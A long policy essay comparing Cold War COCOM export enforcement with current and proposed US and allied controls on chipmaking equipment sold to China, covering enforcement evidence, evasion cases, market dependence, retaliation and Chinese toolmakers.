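Japan, a COCOM member since the early 1950s, rebuilt its enforcement within months of the disclosure. In September 1987 its parliament raised the maximum prison term for export violations from three years to five and the maximum trading ban from one year to three. The longer prison term also extended the time limit for prosecution to five years. MITI increased its licensing staff from 40 to 62 in 1987 and planned to have 103 in 1988, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*. Companies had to submit the original contract with an application, and a council of senior officials met weekly to consider the most sensitive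 sales.

Norway announced a new export control law in June 1987, and its parliament passed one that December. The government proposed to extend the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten and to make violations punishable by up to five years in prison. It also wanted to control services and technology as well as goods, and to make random checks inside companies. The plan called for five to ten export specialists in the customs service and four more licensing officers. Perle had complained that only six officials ran the whole licensing system.

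Companies changed their behavior too. Toshiba Corporation set up an internal program to review strategic exports, the first of its kind in Japan, and MITI promoted it as a model for others. A trade association official said that Japanese firms had sold the Soviet Union almost no machinery in the second half of 1987. Some firms were refusing legal business, and an Eastern European trade official in Tokyo complained that they were too frightened to meet him.

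Both embarrassment and the threat of American sanctions contributed to the reforms. Norway announced its law on June 16, 1987, the day the House of Representatives voted 415 to 1 to demand compensation from Norway and Japan. Japan passed its amendments while the Senate's import ban was pending. American diplomats argued that quiet cooperation was producing the reforms, but the governments they were negotiating with could see what Congress might do. Throughout 1986, Washington had privately asked Japan to act and had received only denials.

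Allied governments already accepted the rule in 1987, so American pressure did not require them to give way on principle, as the pipeline sanctions of 1982 had. Japanese firms also had far more to lose in the American market than to gain in the Soviet one, since the United States accounted for about 38% of Japan's foreign trade and the Soviet Union for 1.3%.

The reforms left one important weakness in Japan's export licensing, since MITI still decided whether to consult anyone else. American officials thought licensing worked best when departments with conflicting interests had to argue over each case. MITI asked the defense agency about the military uses of a product only a few times a month, and a senior Foreign Ministry official said that whether his ministry saw a case was "entirely up to them". Takashi Murakami, of the Japan Association for Trade with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe,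 said concern about Washington's reaction drove Japanese attitudes more than any sense that technology leaks endangered security. In March 1988 an American official who had praised the new system said Washington was waiting to see whether it would last.

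## Catching violations under each kind of rule

To show that Toshiba Machine had broken COCOM's rules, investigators needed to know what its milling machines could do and that they had gone to the Soviet Union. They did not have to find out whether the shipyard was cutting propellers for submarines or for freighters. Supporters of a country-wide ban on chipmaking tools want cases involving China to be as simple, and a ban would reduce what enforcers have to prove. But much of the trade that supporters complain about is legal today, so stricter enforcement of the current rules would not have stopped it.

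### What an enforcer has to prove

| Kind of rule | Facts at shipment | Facts that can change later | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-wide control | what the machine is, and that it is going to China | whether a machine sold to another country has moved on to China | with toolmakers, carriers and customs services, mostly outside China |
| End-use control | which fab will get the machine, what that fab makes, and what the seller knew | whether the machine has moved, or the fab has changed its products | mostly inside the fab |
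| Named-company control | who the buyer is, and sometimes who owns it | whether the buyer has passed the machine to a listed company | in shipping papers and Chinese company records |

End-use cases are especially hard because BIS's rule depends on what the exporter knows. A toolmaker that relied in good faith on a fab's false statement that it made 28-nanometer chips has a defense. The fab that lied is in China, where American agents cannot compel it to let them inspect its plant or records.

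The largest recent case shows how much easier it is to prove that a company sold to a listed buyer than to prove what the buyer made with the machines. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for selling ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) identifies the buyer as SMIC and reports 56 shipments. According to BIS (2026), Applied sent the machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly in 2021 and 2022, and then on to China without a license. BIS needed only the shipping trail and the buyer's name to prove the violation.

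The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. But it came more than three years after the last shipment, and SMIC had bought under its own name.

### Buyers that were not yet on a list

Other buyers were harder to identify. The fullest account is *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It drew on sales data from the five leading toolmakers. The committee called a company restricted if it was on the Entity List or one of two other American lists, or was a known affiliate of a listed company.

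Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted when they bought fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies that Washington had restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Companies that were not yet restricted when they bought must therefore have bought nearly $3 billion more than the year before. The committee suspects that they were substitutes for the companies that Washington had just restricted.

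These figures show where Lam's sales went, but they do not show that any machine reached a listed fab. New fabs also buy a great deal of equipment, whoever owns them. The committee did not look for illegal conduct and alleges none.

Ownership records make the suspicion more convincing. An investment company belonging to the city of Shenzhen owned two new chipmakers, SwaySure and PST, as well as PXW, a fab in Huawei's network that BIS had listed in December 2022. From 2022 to 2024, SwaySure and PST were both among the thirty largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers. BIS did not list them until December 2024, after they had already received much of their equipment.

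McGuire gave Congress a table of companies that were still unlisted in November 2025. He said some unlisted fabs affiliated with Huawei stood across the street from listed ones. He called another company, GTX, a "cut out" created to get around the restrictions on a listed research center. He also said some SMIC subsidiaries on the Entity List could still receive equipment because they faced more lenient license rules than their parent. The table doesn't include evidence for its allegations, but it shows how much corporate research a named-company rule requires.

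### The affiliates rule

BIS tried to shorten that research in September 2025 with what exporters call the Affiliates Rule. A company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies automatically faces the same restrictions as those owners. BIS (2025) counts indirect holdings and adds together the stakes of several listed owners, so two listed companies with 25% each would be enough.

The Affiliates Rule moves much of the work from BIS to the seller. The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that an exporter that knows that a listed company may own part of its customer must work out the percentage, and may need a license before shipping if it cannot.

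BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, about six weeks after publishing it, as part of a trade truce with Beijing. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it through January 10, 2027. The truce expires the same day, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). Until then, a subsidiary is restricted only if BIS has listed it separately or another control applies to it. The MATCH Act would cover fabs belonging to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC regardless of the trade talks.

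Even if it had been in force, the rule would have missed the Shenzhen companies SwaySure and PST. PXW did not own them. All three had the same owner, and the rule would have applied to SwaySure and PST only if BIS had also listed that owner. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants a lower ownership threshold. But no ownership test can catch companies that cooperate without any formal corporate link, which the committee says Chinese companies can do to evade controls.

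### Older machines and newer chips

The Select Committee's data on scanners show that Chinese orders for ASML's better immersion machines, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero after the Dutch government restricted them for all of China in late 2023. Chinese buyers turned to the older NXT:1980i, which American rules at the time restricted only for advanced fabs, and orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. McGuire puts China's purchases of immersion machines at 90 in 2024, or 70% of ASML's total sales of them, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

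The committee says Chinese companies bought the older machines "purportedly" for mature chips and could be diverting them to advanced production. Neither the committee nor McGuire says how many machines have been diverted. The case for diversion rests on the scale of the purchases, the buyers' motives and the fact that an NXT:1980i can print 7-nanometer chips. That is enough reason to worry about the rule, but it would not prove that any one company broke it.

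An end-use rule can fail even if the machine never moves. Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, describes its Fab 6 in Shanghai on a company website as a 28- and 22-nanometer plant. According to Reuters reporting carried in Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), the company began developing 7-nanometer chips there in 2025 with help from the toolmaker SiCarrier. Reuters disclosed the project in March 2026, and in April the Commerce Department sent letters ordering at least a handful of equipment companies to stop certain shipments to Fab 6 and to a second Hua Hong site, which sources believed was still under construction.

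In this case, the building already had tools in it when its purpose changed. American officials acted some months after the work began and could stop only later deliveries. McGuire called the letters a welcome first step but said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Hua Hong might also replace the blocked machines with foreign or Chinese ones.

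### Parts, software and repairs

China's toolmakers need foreign components, and BIS has put most of these companies on the Entity List to cut them off. McGuire told Congress that allied governments have not done the same, except for restricting components specially designed for tools they control country-wide. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept components from several suppliers, so a Chinese company that loses access to an American vacuum pump or power supply can often use a Japanese one.

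Sellers can also violate a named-company rule with ordinary software. In October 2026 the American company Lambda Research agreed to pay $2 million to settle 66 alleged violations, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). Lambda sells optical design programs, most of which need no BIS license for ordinary customers. Its customers included SiCarrier and Huawei's Japanese subsidiary. The company kept providing updates, some of them automatic, after a customer was added to the Entity List. Under a named-company rule, a seller must therefore keep checking its existing customers, whereas a country-wide rule depends on the customer's location, which rarely changes.

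Most repairs by foreign suppliers break no rule, since the servicing ban applies only to Americans. McGuire says allied companies still maintain machines even at SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometer line. The Select Committee found that ASML applied for American licenses in 2023 and 2024 to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries, on applications that also named SwaySure or SiEn, another Huawei-linked chipmaker. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw. ASML did not need permission for most of what it ships from the Netherlands.

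Sales of new machines followed the same pattern. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were restricted at the time. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion, and ASML $2.98 billion. These sales reflect gaps in the rules' coverage, which either a country-wide ban or an allied version of the Entity List could close.

### Where evasion would go under a ban

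Under a country-wide ban, nobody would need to check a buyer's claim that it makes only car chips. Evaders would have to get a machine elsewhere, misdescribe it or buy its parts.

The AI chip trade gives some idea of the traffic through third countries. In October 2022 the United States barred high-end AI chip sales to every buyer in China. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that by November 2026 it had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

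The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes how slow such a case can be. In 2024, officials monitoring chip sales noticed suspicious activity involving Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June American agents and Singaporean police inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive. Prosecutors then took over. When the two departments published this timeline in November 2026, they announced no charges. Officials needed a foreign police force's help even to find out where the chips had gone.

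A tool embargo would need similar help from more governments than the three that negotiated the 2023 controls. The five leading companies and their subsidiaries also build equipment in South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, and Applied's shipments to SMIC passed through Korea. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, found that allies often have nothing like the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. But allies can generally add chipmaking equipment to their own control lists. Dutch or Japanese officials can therefore enforce a list of machines more easily than a list of Chinese companies, provided they have the staff and the will, which Allen and Goldston treat as separate problems from legal authority.

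Exporters could still falsify specifications, as Toshiba Machine did, wherever a control list depends on performance. The Select Committee warns that companies can try to design around the technical limits in the current country-wide controls, which cover more than three dozen kinds of tool. Like McGuire, it would instead control every machine that can process 300-millimeter wafers. An inspector can check wafer size far more easily than overlay, but the embargo would be much wider.

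BIS has recently tried a different response to false declarations by putting the burden of proof on the buyer. TSMC had manufactured chips for a Chinese company called Sophgo that turned out to be Huawei's AI processors. Huawei obtained millions of these chips, according to a congressional letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Under a rule that Morales (2026) describes in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, chipmakers may no longer rely on a customer's statement of what a design can do, and designers must show that their chips comply. TSMC reportedly stopped shipping to Chinese designers while they did so, which threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars.

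Officials could write an end-use rule for tools the same way, denying machines to any fab that could not document its production. They would then not have to prove what the seller knew. But a plant can document its production truthfully one year and change it the next, as Hua Hong's Fab 6 shows.

### What officials would stop learning

License applications give governments information they would otherwise have to get from spies or the press. After BIS listed SMIC in December 2020 with a fairly lenient license policy, two toolmakers filed 262 applications over the next four years to supply it or its affiliates. According to the Select Committee, BIS approved 149 of them and denied 27, with the rest pending or returned without a decision. Officials could learn from these applications which parts of SMIC were ordering equipment, and could attach conditions to a sale.

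Refusing every application would end most of this, because companies would have little reason to apply. American licensing has already moved far in that direction. BIS reported granting only 16 new licenses for Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The Dutch and Japanese governments would lose more, because they still consider applications for Chinese fabs one at a time.

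The information was of limited use, though. SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips for Huawei by 2023, while BIS was still approving some of SMIC's orders. Applications also depend on what the buyer chooses to tell the seller, and governments mostly check afterward. Of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed worldwide in fiscal 2025, only 54 took place before the goods shipped. Fab 6 was an unlisted plant that made older chips, so it could receive much American equipment without any application.

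The Select Committee proposes other ways to monitor tools that remain legal to sell. Toolmakers would sell only to the final user, notify BIS of each export, inspect their customers' fabs regularly and fit suitable machines with location trackers. A tracker could reveal that a scanner had left a car-chip plant, but not that the plant had started making processors. Inspections could reveal that change if toolmakers were willing to report their own customers.

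### Fewer sellers and larger machines

Enforcers today have some advantages that COCOM's members lacked. Five companies sell most of the world's chipmaking tools, whereas COCOM's members had to watch hundreds of small trading firms and personal computers sold in shops everywhere. ASML sold 418 lithography systems in 2024. McGuire's figures imply that only about 130 were immersion machines, few enough for a government to register each one and ask each year where it is.

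A register of chipmaking tools helps enforcers under any of the rules, but most under a country-wide ban, because it can show that a scanner sold to Malaysia is still there. It helps less with etching and deposition machines, which are cheaper and more numerous, and with spare parts.

Large tools are also harder to smuggle. An EUV machine fills three Boeing 747s, and immersion scanners are too bulky and delicate to pass through a chain of small trading firms as easily as a crate of processors. But size does not make a machine harder to misdescribe, and Toshiba Machine shipped its huge mills openly.

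Today's chipmaking tools also depend far more on their makers than the tools smuggled to the Soviets did, which traders sometimes serviced themselves. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk. A scanner that arrived through a front company would need the same servicing, and its maker would have good reason to ask how it got there.

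Experts disagree about what would happen if the makers withdrew. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML, and some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect the tools to stop within a year. ChinaTalk itself doubts this. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and a Chinese employer could take them on. The Beijing company RSLaser could supply light sources, and unauthorized copies of parts are common in the industry. A lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects ASML's installed machines to pass to a Chinese rival, Shanghai Aishengna, which could take them apart and study them.

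A ban on repairs would also be harder to police than a ban on scanners, because investigators would have to detect a Chinese engineer replacing a Chinese-made part inside a Chinese fab, with no border crossing to record. By one estimate, Chinese fabs already have at least 340 DUV machines. A government that licensed repairs could require ASML's engineers to report where many of these machines are and roughly what they are printing. Refusing all repairs would put the most pressure on the fabs, but the government would lose this information.

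## Where the comparison fails: China's place in the chip market

The few companies that sell chipmaking tools would be easier to police than COCOM's exporters were, but they earn much of their income in China. COCOM's members never depended so heavily on the Soviet bloc. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most about a tenth of their total trade, and far less for some members, such as Japan.

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno cite China's central place in the world economy as a main reason to expect more trouble with allies than COCOM had. China's position does make a ban more costly, but it also gives Chinese industry more to lose than Soviet industry had.

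### What the toolmakers sell to China

China bought more Western tools after the controls began than before. It accounted for about 15% of ASML's machine sales in 2022, according to Hindustan Times. Caixin Global (2026) reports that its share rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. The House Select Committee found that in 2024 China bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading toolmakers, including KLA and Tokyo Electron. That was nearly 39% of the five companies' total sales.

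The share has since fallen unevenly. The ASML figures below for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. The Applied Materials figures come from Asianet Newsable and The Straits Times' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026). The Lam figures come from Lam Research (2026) and EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026).

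| Company | Period | China's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 2022 | about 15% (machines only) |
| ASML | 2024 | 36% |
| ASML | 2025 | 29% |
| ASML | January–September 2026 | 19% |
| Applied Materials | quarter to January 2024 | 45% |
| Applied Materials | quarter to October 2025 | 29% |
| Applied Materials | quarter to October 2026 | 25% |
| Lam Research | quarter to September 2025 | 43% |
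| Lam Research | quarter to June 2026 | 26% |
| Lam Research | quarter to September 2026 | 35% |

China can buy more equipment even as its share of a toolmaker's sales falls. Applied's sales there rose about 35% in the year to October 2026, to $2.64 billion a quarter, while China's share of its sales dropped by four points. Lam's sales there rose about 25%, to $2.89 billion. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States increased their spending on equipment for AI chips even faster. ASML is the exception, with sales in China expected to be about €9 billion this year, down from about €10.2 billion in 2024.

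American toolmakers have already lost part of this market. In November 2025 Applied Materials' chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said foreign competitors could still sell to Chinese customers that his company could not. Applied estimated that the restrictions had closed off about 10% of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that in fiscal 2025, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. A common ban would impose a loss on ASML and Tokyo Electron that Applied and Lam have partly absorbed.

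The Cold War figure covers the trade of whole countries, while these shares cover the income of single companies. A ban on chipmaking tools would affect a much smaller part of Dutch or Japanese trade than the embargo on the Soviet bloc did. But the Cold War losses were spread over makers of turbines, trucks, computers and machine tools in more than a dozen countries, and few of those companies had a fifth of their sales at stake.

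### What a ban on immersion scanners would cost ASML

ASML would lose the most from the MATCH Act's ban on DUV immersion machines. A rough estimate takes three steps:

1. ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, about 20% of them in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That is about €8.9 billion.
2. Part of this is servicing and upgrades, which the bill would license separately. In 2025 China accounted for 33% of ASML's machine sales, ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* (2026) reported. That comes to about €8.1 billion out of total Chinese sales of €9.5 billion, or 85%. The same proportion this year would make €7.6 billion.
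3. ASML does not publish how much of its Chinese machine revenue comes from immersion scanners. If the 90 that McGuire counts for 2024 sold for about €75 million each, they made up three-quarters of it. Three-quarters of €7.6 billion is €5.7 billion.

On these assumptions, a complete ban would cost ASML about 13% of its revenue. If immersion scanners made up only half of the Chinese machine sales, the loss would be €3.8 billion, or 8% to 9% of revenue. The loss would also be smaller if ASML's 20% forecast covers only machines, as Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) reports. Exempt foreign-owned fabs in China would also keep buying, which would reduce the loss further.

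The net loss depends on whether other buyers want the scanners, and at present many do. In mid-2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 130 immersion machines for the year and planned to add 30% in 2027. By October it expected demand to exceed even the larger output in both 2027 and 2028. Its finance chief has said that other regions could partly make up for lost Chinese sales, according to Newsquawk's *ASML (ASML NA) CFO says low end of 2026 sales forecast range*. If the MATCH Act's deadline falls in the second half of 2027, the ban would start at about the best time for ASML.

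That protection would not last through a slump. In 2025, makers of mainstream chips outside China bought fewer DUV machines than ASML had expected, but stronger Chinese orders made up the difference, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Under a ban, ASML could not have relied on those orders.

Critics of the ban also argue that Chinese sales pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. The companies' accounts give this argument limited support, at least for now. ASML made a gross profit of €17.3 billion in 2025 and spent €4.7 billion on research and development. If its Chinese business earned the average margin, about €5 billion of that profit came from China, and the remaining €12 billion would have covered the research budget more than twice over. Without its Chinese gross profit in the September quarter, Lam would still have had a gross profit of nearly three times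 its total operating expenses. If a company with such margins cut research after losing its Chinese sales, it would be choosing to do so under pressure from shareholders.

### Car chips and memory

The Soviet Union sold no chips that Western manufacturers needed, but China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, according to Hindustan Times. These chips go into cars and consumer electronics worldwide, so the ban would also affect buyers in countries that have no dispute with China and no part in the negotiations.

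A ban on selling immersion scanners to China would first limit the growth of its chip output. Fabs that already have scanners could keep making chips if they could get repairs, but new fabs could not open without the machines, and supply would tighten as demand rose. A carmaker would probably notice this over several years, as the capacity it had counted on was not built. Refusing repairs would do damage much sooner, because it would reduce the output of existing lines.

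The immersion ban does not put every car chip at risk. Fabs generally print chips at 65 nanometers and above with "dry" DUV machines, which use no film of water, and the ban does not cover those. McGuire's broader rule for all 300-millimeter tools would cover many of these machines.

Factories elsewhere could eventually fill the gap, but they have not yet begun to on any significant scale. Lam expects spending on mature-chip equipment outside China to strengthen in 2027 after little growth this year, according to Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits*. Those factories would also compete for tools with AI chipmakers, who are paying for priority. The scanners that China could no longer buy would help if toolmakers sent them to mature-chip factories.

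Memory chips are a more immediate worry. Prices are soaring, and Hindustan Times reports that the industry is counting on new Chinese supply to bring them down. The MATCH Act would cut off CXMT and YMTC, the two Chinese companies best placed to provide that supply, from nearly all foreign equipment. Other memory makers are also expanding, and ASML expects its sales of equipment for memory chips to rise by about 75% this year. But much of the new capacity is for the advanced memory that AI systems use, so buyers of older kinds may see little of it.

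Supporters of a ban see the same concentration as a reason to act. If China keeps adding mature fabs at its present pace, carmakers will depend on it even more, and Beijing will have more leverage in the next dispute. Beijing has already used this leverage once. In 2025, during a dispute with the Dutch government, it stopped exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch-based company with a Chinese owner that makes simple chips for cars. Shipments resumed only after Presidents Xi and Trump met in late October. A ban would make chips scarcer in the next few years but reduce dependence later, and neither side has published an estimate that measures both effects in the same units.

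Foreign companies also make chips inside China, which no Western chipmaker did in the Soviet Union. Samsung produces storage memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix produces DRAM in Wuxi, and TSMC has a plant in Nanjing. The bill exempts such fabs from its country-wide control because a ban that stopped them would hurt South Korean and Taiwanese companies more than it hurt Beijing. These fabs also matter to toolmakers. Lam's finance chief expected sales in China to fall sharply in the last quarter of 2026 because domestic customers were buying less, while demand from multinational customers there stayed reasonably strong.

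### Retaliation

The Soviet Union had little that Western industry could not buy elsewhere. When American officials worried about Siberian gas in 1982, they were trying to prevent dependence on it. China already refines nearly all of the world's primary gallium and most of its rare earths, and it is the largest producer of germanium. Gallium goes into radar and power chips, germanium into infrared optics, and rare earths into the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and lithography machines.

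Beijing has used these materials repeatedly since the chip controls began:

- In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its first scanner rule, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licenses.
- In December 2024, a day after BIS issued its rule on foreign-made tools, China banned sales of both metals to the United States.
- In April 2025 it required licenses for seven rare earths, in answer to President Trump's tariffs.
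- In October 2025 it claimed authority over some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This resembled the American foreign direct product rule.

In November 2025, China suspended its 2024 ban and its October 2025 rules under the truce that expires on January 10, 2027. The president may sign the defense package only weeks before that date, in which case Beijing would be deciding whether to extend the suspensions just as the MATCH Act became law.

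ASML warns in its annual report that countries subject to export controls may adopt countermeasures that leave the company facing conflicting laws, and it mentions Chinese mineral controls as a threat to its suppliers and customers. It began planning for limits on rare earths in early 2024, with a focus on magnets, according to *ASML FY2025 Annual Report Deep Dive* (Jason, 2026), an AI-assisted digest of the report.

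Retaliation could also increase ASML's loss. An immersion ban alone would put perhaps €5.7 billion a year at risk, but China could respond by refusing ASML's dry machines, upgrades and service contracts as well, which would put the whole €8.9 billion at risk. This would hurt China's own fabs, so Beijing would be more likely to refuse products that a Chinese supplier was ready to replace.

China's power to withhold magnets weakens with use, as export controls do. A manufacturer that has lost its supply once has good reason to pay for a mine or a refinery somewhere else, and governments have good reason to help. But refineries take years to build, and in the meantime Chinese pressure can sway Washington directly, as it seems to have done in 2025, when the administration lifted its controls on chip-design software. COCOM's members quarreled about the cost of the embargo, but they did not have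 to worry that Moscow could halt their assembly lines.

### Chinese toolmakers

Chinese fabs have a growing selection of domestic tools, whereas a Soviet factory that could not get a Western machine had a poor selection of domestic ones and little incentive to try them. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, Hindustan Times reports.

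How much of this the controls caused is disputed. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that Beijing wanted to replace foreign tools long before it faced serious controls. A Chinese government roadmap of September 2015 set these targets, among others:

- half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometer processes to be Chinese before 2020;
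- 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometer processes to be Chinese before 2025;
- Chinese-made DUV immersion machines before 2025;
- Chinese-made EUV machines before 2030.

CSIS also points to industries in which China built competitors even though the West did not restrict sales. China came to dominate both solar cells and the machines that make them. Tesla's Shanghai factory now gets more than 95% of its parts locally, and the suppliers it helped to train also serve its Chinese rivals. Before October 2022, Western toolmakers' service businesses were helping Chinese fabs develop advanced processes, and Chinese toolmakers could buy American components and advice.

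Threats did change behavior, however. In 2019, a year after Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE, YMTC assigned more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work full time on removing American technology from its production. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time. CSIS concludes that the controls made Chinese companies want local tools more, and that later controls made those tools harder to develop by cutting off foreign help.

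Bernstein's estimates fit that reading. Its figure for 2023 was 15%, so local suppliers gained about three points a year before then and somewhat more afterward. The estimates are too rough to prove much, but the gains look like a steady climb, not a sudden response to the rules. CSIS's count for 2023 was lower, at 9.6%, so the level is uncertain too.

Averages also hide China's weakest category, lithography. The roadmap's deadline for immersion machines has passed, and no Chinese company makes them in volume. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He called a major Chinese rival unlikely and said people had been predicting one for 25 years. He said losing access to ASML's tools would give Chinese firms "a lot more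 motivation", but they would still have a very long way to go.

Fouquet has an interest in both halves of that answer. Investors want to hear that no competitor is close, and legislators might drop the ban if they believed it would create one. Both claims could still be true. While Chinese fabs can buy an NXT:1980i, a local scanner has to match it to win customers. After a ban, a much worse machine would sell, and its maker would get the orders and factory experience needed to improve it.

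### Stockpiled scanners and SMIC's chips

China's fabs have also prepared by buying tools early. By one estimate they now own 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as when 2023 ended. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and the Dutch deposition-tool maker ASM said Chinese customers would soon buy less because they had yet to "digest" the tools they had already bought. CSIS took this as a sign that many machines had not yet been installed.

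The expected drop came late and was modest. China's demand for DUV machines in 2025 was stronger than ASML had forecast, and in the third quarter of 2026 China still accounted for 23% of the company's machine sales. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, described underlying demand as strong for 2027 and beyond, citing new fabs for mainstream logic and memory. Some buyers may also be hurrying to order ahead of the MATCH Act. Either way, their purchases suggest that they do not consider 340 machines enough.

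SMIC uses some of these scanners to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Only about 40% of its chips are usable, against the usual 80%, so it has to print 250 chips to get 100 good ones, where another manufacturer would print 125. Each chip also needs more exposures because of multi-patterning. Each good chip therefore takes several times the normal scanner time, and the number of scanners limits how many processors China can make. David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein, thinks the process has also reached its limit. He told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools.

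A ban on new machines would stop China from adding more, but China could still choose which chips to make on the machines it has. Beijing could move scanners from car chips to AI processors, or tell fabs to do so, and leave civilian buyers short. Soviet planners made a similar choice when they gave fighter radar the best engineers and materials. So a country-wide ban could cut China's output of mature chips first and AI chips last, at least until the machines wore out. To prevent this, supporters of the ban would need strict limits on servicing, which would do the most harm to everyone else's chip supply.

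### Why dependence makes denial more effective

A ban on chipmaking tools could speed up China's work on its own scanners and still leave it with fewer chips for years, while engineers tried to make those scanners work. Hindustan Times argues that the MATCH Act would hurt Western companies "while doing little to slow China's push towards self-sufficiency in chips". That may be true, but the same article accepts that China could not expand its production of 28-nanometer chips without new DUV machines, which is a large effect.

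Supporters of the controls can also argue that China has fewer alternative suppliers than the Soviet Union had. Moscow could look for a machine tool in many countries, but a Chinese fab that cannot buy immersion DUV machines from ASML can turn only to Nikon, because Canon makes other DUV machines but not immersion ones. The Dutch and Japanese governments can therefore close this market together, while COCOM's members had that much control over very few of the goods on their lists.

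Chinese fabs use foreign machines much better than Soviet factories did, so Lind and Mastanduno worry more about machines that leak through the controls. By the same reasoning, each machine kept out hurts China more than it would have hurt the Soviet Union. Which effect is larger depends on leakage. Leakage should be low for bulky scanners that two companies make and service. It would be higher for etching tools, spare parts and components, and Chinese substitutes for these are closer to matching the foreign products.

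China's place in the market therefore strengthens the case for banning immersion scanners and weakens the case for a longer list of controls. Controls on most other tools would cost allies sales that Chinese suppliers could increasingly take, and each added item would give Beijing another reason to withhold minerals. The cost to toolmakers and the threat of retaliation also weigh against a scanner ban, but they mainly affect how long allied governments would maintain it, and much less whether it would work while in force.

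A ban would immediately stop the supply of scanners to Chinese fabs, while toolmakers could sell most of what they make elsewhere for the next year or two. After that, other markets might cool, installed machines would need more repairs, and Chinese engineers would have had several years with customers who could not buy foreign scanners. A ban that held for five years, the term in the House text, would achieve most of its aim if a usable Chinese scanner took ten years to arrive. If one arrived in three, the Netherlands and Japan would have given up their largest source of demand for older machines and gained a competitor.
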